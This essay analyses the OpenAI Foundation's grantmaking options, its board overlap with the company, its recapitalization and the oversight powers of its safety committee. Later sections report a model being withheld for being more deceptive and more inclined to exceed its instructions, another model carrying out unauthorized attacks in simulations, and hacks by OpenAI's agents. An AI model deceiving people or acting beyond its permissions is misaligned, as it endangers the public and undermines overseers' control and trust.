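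### Plans addressed to the Foundation

In spring 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* offered $20,000 in prizes for short essays. One of the questions was what the entrant would do if put in charge of the OpenAI Foundation. Patel received more than 600 essays across all the questions.

The winner, which Patel published in *Blog prize winners*, came from Jassi Pannu, who works on biosecurity at Johns Hopkins University. She would spend $40 billion to $60 billion over ten years to stop diseases from spreading through the air. Her main tool is far-UVC lamps, which kill germs with ultraviolet light at wavelengths considered safe for people. The plan has four parts:

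- $5 billion for trials, safety studies and a full specification for the lamps
- $15 billion in advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy a product once it meets set standards
- $15 billion to $25 billion to install the lamps in hospitals, schools, airports and workplaces
- $3 billion to $5 billion to build political support and train people who will work on the problem in government

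The items add up to $38–50 billion, somewhat less than Pannu's total. Her best argument is that the spending would be worthwhile even if nobody engineered a pandemic, because it would also prevent ordinary flu. But the evidence is still limited. She expects trials to show a reduction in transmission of more than 30% by the end of the third year, after the Foundation has started making purchase commitments and installing lamps. The plan fits Zaremba's biosecurity area well, but it would not make an AI model easier to control.

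The Counterfactual's *How to actually spend billions on AI safety*, another entry, argues that research cannot absorb billions because only a few thousand people work on AI risk, and that safety research is effectively optional until laws make companies use it. It would therefore spend billions on mass media and billions more on politics. The media money would pay for films made for streaming services, national advertising, polling and coalitions of groups that already have grievances about AI. For scale, the essay cites the $200 million to $300 million cost of making and marketing a blockbuster film. *The AI Doc*, the field's largest media project so far, sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets in the United States.

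The essay also proposes more lobbying and new super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. It contrasts the $105 million that the AI industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by one safety group, the CAIS Action Fund. The imbalance is real, but the Foundation could do little about the electoral side because US law forbids charities to spend money on election campaigns. The law also limits their lobbying. The sums are also smaller than the essay implies. The industry's lobbying, its $125 million super PAC and Meta's $65 million for state elections add up to $295 million, so even matching all of it would not take billions.

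Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* suggests ways the Foundation could use its capital without giving all of it away. The Foundation could act as a venture studio, choosing ideas for new organizations and then finding people to run them. To show the possible scale, the essay notes that one such studio, Sutter Hill, invested $3.1 billion in 2021. The Foundation could also subsidize AI for tax and customs offices in poorer countries, or back insurers against losses from cyberattacks and rogue AI agents. The insurance idea has a serious flaw if the backing is OpenAI stock, because a disaster caused by an OpenAI model would lower the stock's value just when the insurers needed to be paid.

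Prizes would fund alignment more directly. *Pulling on AI safety with money* proposes committing billions of dollars to prizes for specified results, such as a measured reduction in the risk that someone steals a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Experts would first decide what each result was worth. One illustrative price is $1.2 billion for automating a method of tracing how a model reaches its outputs. A commenter objected that many alignment problems have no reliable measure of success. The clearest exception is formal verification, mathematical proof that a system has a given property, because a judge can check the proof. For most other goals, a prize based on a badly chosen measure would pay people for meeting it without making AI safer.

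### How much the safety field can absorb

The shortage of people who can assess grants is severe but may be easier to fix than it looks. The Counterfactual estimates that AI safety has only 30 to 60 grantmakers. At Coefficient, three investigators on the technical safety team handled $140 million in 2025, or about $47 million each. At that rate, assessing $1 billion a year would take about 21 investigators. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, reported that his team had tripled its staff and its grants in a year, with about the same impact per dollar. That suggests good projects had gone unfunded for lack of people to assess them, at least at the past year's scale.

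New organizations can also take large sums quickly if experienced researchers run them. Resolution, an alignment group launched only in June 2026, described its funding in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Berger called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of the $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed, and the rest depends on hiring and how much computing power the group needs. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, but few people with comparable experience are free to start another such group.

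Applications to the Alignment Project give another rough measure. If all of UK AISI's £27 million went to the first 60 projects, funding all 800 or so applications at the same average would cost about £360 million ($480 million), though some of the rejected projects were presumably weak.

Salaries could use more of the money. The Counterfactual proposes paying senior researchers $500,000 to $1 million a year to leave AI companies for safety work, and a thousand of them at the higher figure would cost $1 billion a year. Together, these figures suggest that technical safety could use several hundred million dollars a year more than it gets now, and perhaps $1 billion within a few years. They do not support spending tens of billions on it. To give on Manheim's scale, the Foundation would have to spend most of the money on global health or on physical projects such as Pannu's.

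Other donors may soon compete for the same safety projects. Berger told Smith that new AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI's and Anthropic's stock market listings went as planned and donors spent a tenth of their new assets each year. Anthropic listed in November. If even a small part of that money goes to AI safety, the Foundation's grants will make more difference before the money arrives than after. Spending $1 billion a year on safety would take less than 0.5% of the Foundation's wealth, at the November 2026 estimate of its stake, so funding alignment would hardly reduce what it could give to GiveWell.

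## Doubts about the Foundation's independence from the company

The Foundation's directors decide how much it gives to safety, and most of them also sit on the company's board. Critics expect those directors to favour the company and grant money to flow back to it. They also argue that the recapitalization had already deprived the public of most of what OpenAI owed it.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

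The Foundation had eight directors when the recapitalization closed. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation — key-event*, a fact-checking page that quotes OpenAI's own account, lists them as Taylor (chair), Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the company's board.

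Mowshowitz wrote at the time that the Foundation's board was "essentially captured by Altman" and identical to the company's. The two boards differed by one person. Whether Altman had captured the Foundation's board is a judgement about loyalty, and comparing the boards' members can't settle it. The directors had voted unanimously for a deal that Mowshowitz considered a theft from their own charity. They also knew that after the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, he returned within days, and only D'Angelo kept his seat among the four directors who had dismissed him.

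The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, gave the Foundation a year to separate the boards slightly. Delaware wanted at least two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board. Kolter was already one, and Paul Christiano became the second on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. The Foundation says Christiano is only a non-voting observer at the company, so it appears to have met Delaware's condition.

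The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI is less clear. It required at least one "current" director besides Kolter to serve on the nonprofit's board but not the company's within the year. If "current" means someone who was a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the original members had to give up a seat at the company. If it means anyone serving when the year ended, Christiano counts. This looser reading matches Delaware's condition and is probably what both sides intended.

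The number of shared directors also grew. By July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had announced that David Vélez, who runs the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, were joining both its own board and the company's. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors now also sit on the company's board, compared with seven of eight at the start, and they can outvote the other two.

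Still, Christiano would be an odd choice for a board that the company controlled. Whitmer had wondered in his November 2025 interview whether the extra director would be a real safety expert or a "shill". Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years.

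By November, Christiano's estimate of the risk of AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10%. He also said that developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security was too weak to prevent theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. His appointment to the board is good evidence that it tolerates open disagreement, but does not show that the other directors will act on that disagreement.

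The overlap between the two boards may matter more for grants than for safety decisions. On safety and security, the memorandum requires even the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. No such rule covers philanthropy. If the Foundation considers selling shares when the company wants money from the same investors, a director on both boards owes loyalty to both organizations. A grant to a watchdog that criticizes OpenAI would create a similar conflict.

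California's remedy is annual training for the directors who sit on both boards, covering their separate duties. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. LAist reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news organization CalMatters asked for more detail about safeguards for the Foundation's independence.

### Grants that return as sales or publicity

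Garrison Lovely, a journalist who followed the restructuring, predicted that the nonprofit would mostly buy OpenAI's services for other charities. Mowshowitz repeated the prediction in October 2025. He expected the company to recapture much of the value and to use the grants to market itself and satisfy critics. He thought the first $50 million community fund already looked like this and expected much of the health money to return to OpenAI too.

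The community grants do not support this prediction. Recipients in the 2026 fund may use any company's AI tools or none, and PICO California reported no unusual restrictions on its 2025 grant. But these are small grants to local groups, few of which would have been large customers. The prediction is harder to check for AI resilience, where the Foundation has not named its grantees and plans to supply some with AI as well as money.

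Whether that plan would enrich the company depends on who pays. Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation free use of the models, tools and staff time it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The memorandum does not specify whether this covers AI for grantees. If it does, the Foundation has no reason to spend grant money on OpenAI's models, although grantees could still get used to using them.

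The size of the grants also makes a purely financial motive unlikely. Even if recipients spent all of the roughly $1 billion in grants approved in 2026 on the company's products, the revenue would matter little to a company valued at $1.25 trillion. Publicity is a more plausible benefit. The Foundation carries the company's name, so a popular grant improves the company's reputation whatever software the recipient uses. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the Foundation to a corporate foundation that serves its parent business.

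Grantees might also soften their criticism in the hope of another grant, even without a clause requiring it. One sign against this is that in May 2026 Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that includes PICO, was still pressing California to reopen the recapitalization.

The critics have a better argument about staffing. Trefethen, who heads the health programme, came from outside and has no obvious stake in OpenAI's reputation, but Zaremba and Makanju both came from the company. Zaremba heads AI resilience, the programme most likely to fund research that embarrasses OpenAI. His experience is useful for that job, but an outsider would find it easier to fund such research.

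### What the nonprofit gave up

Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps on investors' profits totaled about $272 billion. The table is based on that figure and on the simplifying assumption that investors would have received the first $272 billion and the nonprofit the rest.

| Total profit paid to owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
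|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus anything from the warrant |

The new arrangement protects the nonprofit if the company does only moderately well and costs it a great deal if the company succeeds on the scale OpenAI has predicted. The table is only a rough guide. Mowshowitz thought Levine's figure was too low, and later investment would have raised the caps further. The Foundation's stake has since fallen below 26%.

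The Midas Project emphasized the scenarios in which OpenAI makes the most money. OpenAI had said that if it succeeded, "orders of magnitude" more money would go to the nonprofit than to investors. The group concluded that humanity had given up "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars" that it was already entitled to.

Mowshowitz estimated the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought a case could be made for more than $500 billion, but he left the full calculation to others. The nonprofit received $130 billion, so for it to have lost $250 billion, its old claim would have to have been worth $380 billion, or 76% of the company at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. A loss of $500 billion is impossible at that valuation, because the old claim would have been worth more than the whole company.

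But he believed the company was worth well over $500 billion, and he mentioned a possible stock market listing at $1 trillion. At that valuation, a loss of $250 billion implies that the nonprofit's old claim was 51% of the company, a much more plausible figure. Removing the caps may have caused some of the later rise in value, since investors pay more for shares with no limit on their returns.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post gave the best economic reply, arguing that without a normal corporate structure, OpenAI would have struggled to raise money, and the nonprofit's larger share might have been worth less than its present 26%. SoftBank, for instance, had made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on a restructuring. Mowshowitz accepted that future investors might refuse a cap, but he did not see why earlier investors, including Microsoft, should have theirs lifted too. Microsoft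 made concessions in return, including giving up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, but these mostly helped OpenAI's for-profit company.

The official answer, which Whitmer gave in his interview, is that the attorneys general hired their own financial advisers to check that the deal was fair. This is more reassuring than OpenAI's word alone, but the memorandum does not record an independent finding that the price was fair. It lists fairness among the representations by OpenAI that California relied on. It also says that California's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having left out no material facts.

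Eyes on OpenAI has since challenged that condition. The coalition argued that evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggested the company had withheld important information, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). It cited messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that raised doubts about who had chosen OpenAI's board. It asked California for a review of the board's independence, and for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the company's stock market listing.

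Later that month a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Mowshowitz had called the suit the last major obstacle to the recapitalization. The verdict left the Foundation's stake and control in place but did not resolve the request the coalition had made to the attorney general.

Whitmer thought the worst loss was the nonprofit's expected control over AGI, not money. OpenAI's earlier structure implied that once AGI existed, the nonprofit alone would govern it and Microsoft's rights to the technology would end. Now the company may sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models last until 2032. He called this a "poignant loss", which a larger stake would not have prevented.

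### The open letter and the subpoenas

Encode and The Midas Project had raised many of these issues before the deal closed. In August 2025, The Midas Project, Eyes on OpenAI and the lead writers of an earlier campaign called Not For Private Gain, including Calvin, published an open letter to OpenAI. More than 100 people and groups signed it, according to Encode (2025). They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, more than 50 professors and nine former OpenAI employees.

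The letter's signatories asked seven questions about control and transparency, none of them about which causes the nonprofit should fund. They wanted to know whether OpenAI still had a legal duty to put its charitable mission first, whether the nonprofit would lose power, and whether its directors had financial conflicts. They also asked about the profit caps, the commercial use of AGI, OpenAI's commitment to its charter, and the agreement governing relations between the nonprofit and the business.

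OpenAI answered several of the questions two months later by completing the recapitalization. The nonprofit kept formal control, and the company had to publish the charter. The recapitalization also removed the profit caps and gave the company the right to commercialize AGI. Eyes on OpenAI was still asking about directors' conflicts of interest in May 2026.

OpenAI also sent subpoenas to Encode, The Midas Project and other nonprofits that had criticized the restructuring, as part of its legal fight with Musk. In October 2025 Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home. OpenAI said it wanted to learn whether Musk was behind the opposition, and Encode and The Midas Project denied that he funded them. OpenAI had some reason to ask Encode, which had filed a brief in the case. But OpenAI also used the subpoenas to ask for communications about its governance, and such demands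 can be expensive for small organizations to answer. OpenAI's treatment of these critics makes it harder to trust that the Foundation would fund them.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) defended the deal, saying the state had won concessions on charitable assets and safety. Mowshowitz called the financial terms a theft but thought the provisions on control had "real teeth" and were about as good as anyone could have hoped for.

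The Foundation's power over the company's directors comes from a special class of shares, which only the Foundation's board can decide to give up. Mowshowitz asked what would happen if Altman wanted the board to do so. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to change who controls the company or to weaken the shares' rights. California may hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense, but it would have to go to court to stop it.

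The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and the company must accept its decisions on safety. The committee can halt a model's release even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. In late 2025 its four members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Christiano has since joined, so the committee has five members if nobody has left, and three of them also sit on the company's board.

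The committee's four members were part-time volunteers with no permanent staff, and Whitmer was not sure they had the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions. He wanted the committee to hire its own staff. The Midas Project worried that the company would define "safety and security" narrowly and treat release dates or the allocation of computing power as ordinary business. Mowshowitz would have liked the Foundation to be able to dismiss the chief executive directly, because replacing directors first could take too long in an emergency.

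The memorandum deals much less with philanthropy. It requires the Foundation to pursue its charitable purpose and to make directors available to the attorney general twice a year. It does not set a minimum for grants, restrict who may receive them, or prevent grantees from spending the money on OpenAI's products. The Foundation could therefore comply with every clause and still choose grants that suit the company.

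### How the powers worked in 2026

The clearest case of OpenAI holding back a model came in September 2026, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and more inclined to exceed its instructions. Jackson presents the cancellation as the company's own decision and does not mention the committee. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also attributes the decision to OpenAI.

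The committee may have pressed for the cancellation in private, or managers may have acted because they knew the committee could overrule them. The structure would have worked in either case, but outsiders could not tell. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". There is still no clear public example of the committee stopping a release against the company's wishes.

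The Foundation's committee did not stop OpenAI from releasing the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents. Later in September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson concludes that governments should decide which models are safe to release. Even a diligent Foundation committee would not satisfy him, because it is still part of OpenAI.

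In October Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, appealed to the committee and two other oversight bodies. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. They denied having leaked information to the press. This is one side of an employment dispute, but such fear would directly weaken the committee, because its part-time directors have no staff of their own and depend on employees to tell them what managers leave out.

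State oversight has been more visible. Mowshowitz doubted in 2025 that Delaware would ever carry out its threat of legal action. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the Foundation and the company over hacks by OpenAI's agents that summer. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. By suing the Foundation as well, the state treats it as responsible for the company it controls.

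Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigations. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are accurate, the regular meetings and "timely information" that OpenAI promised in the memorandum have not given California what it needs to supervise either organization.
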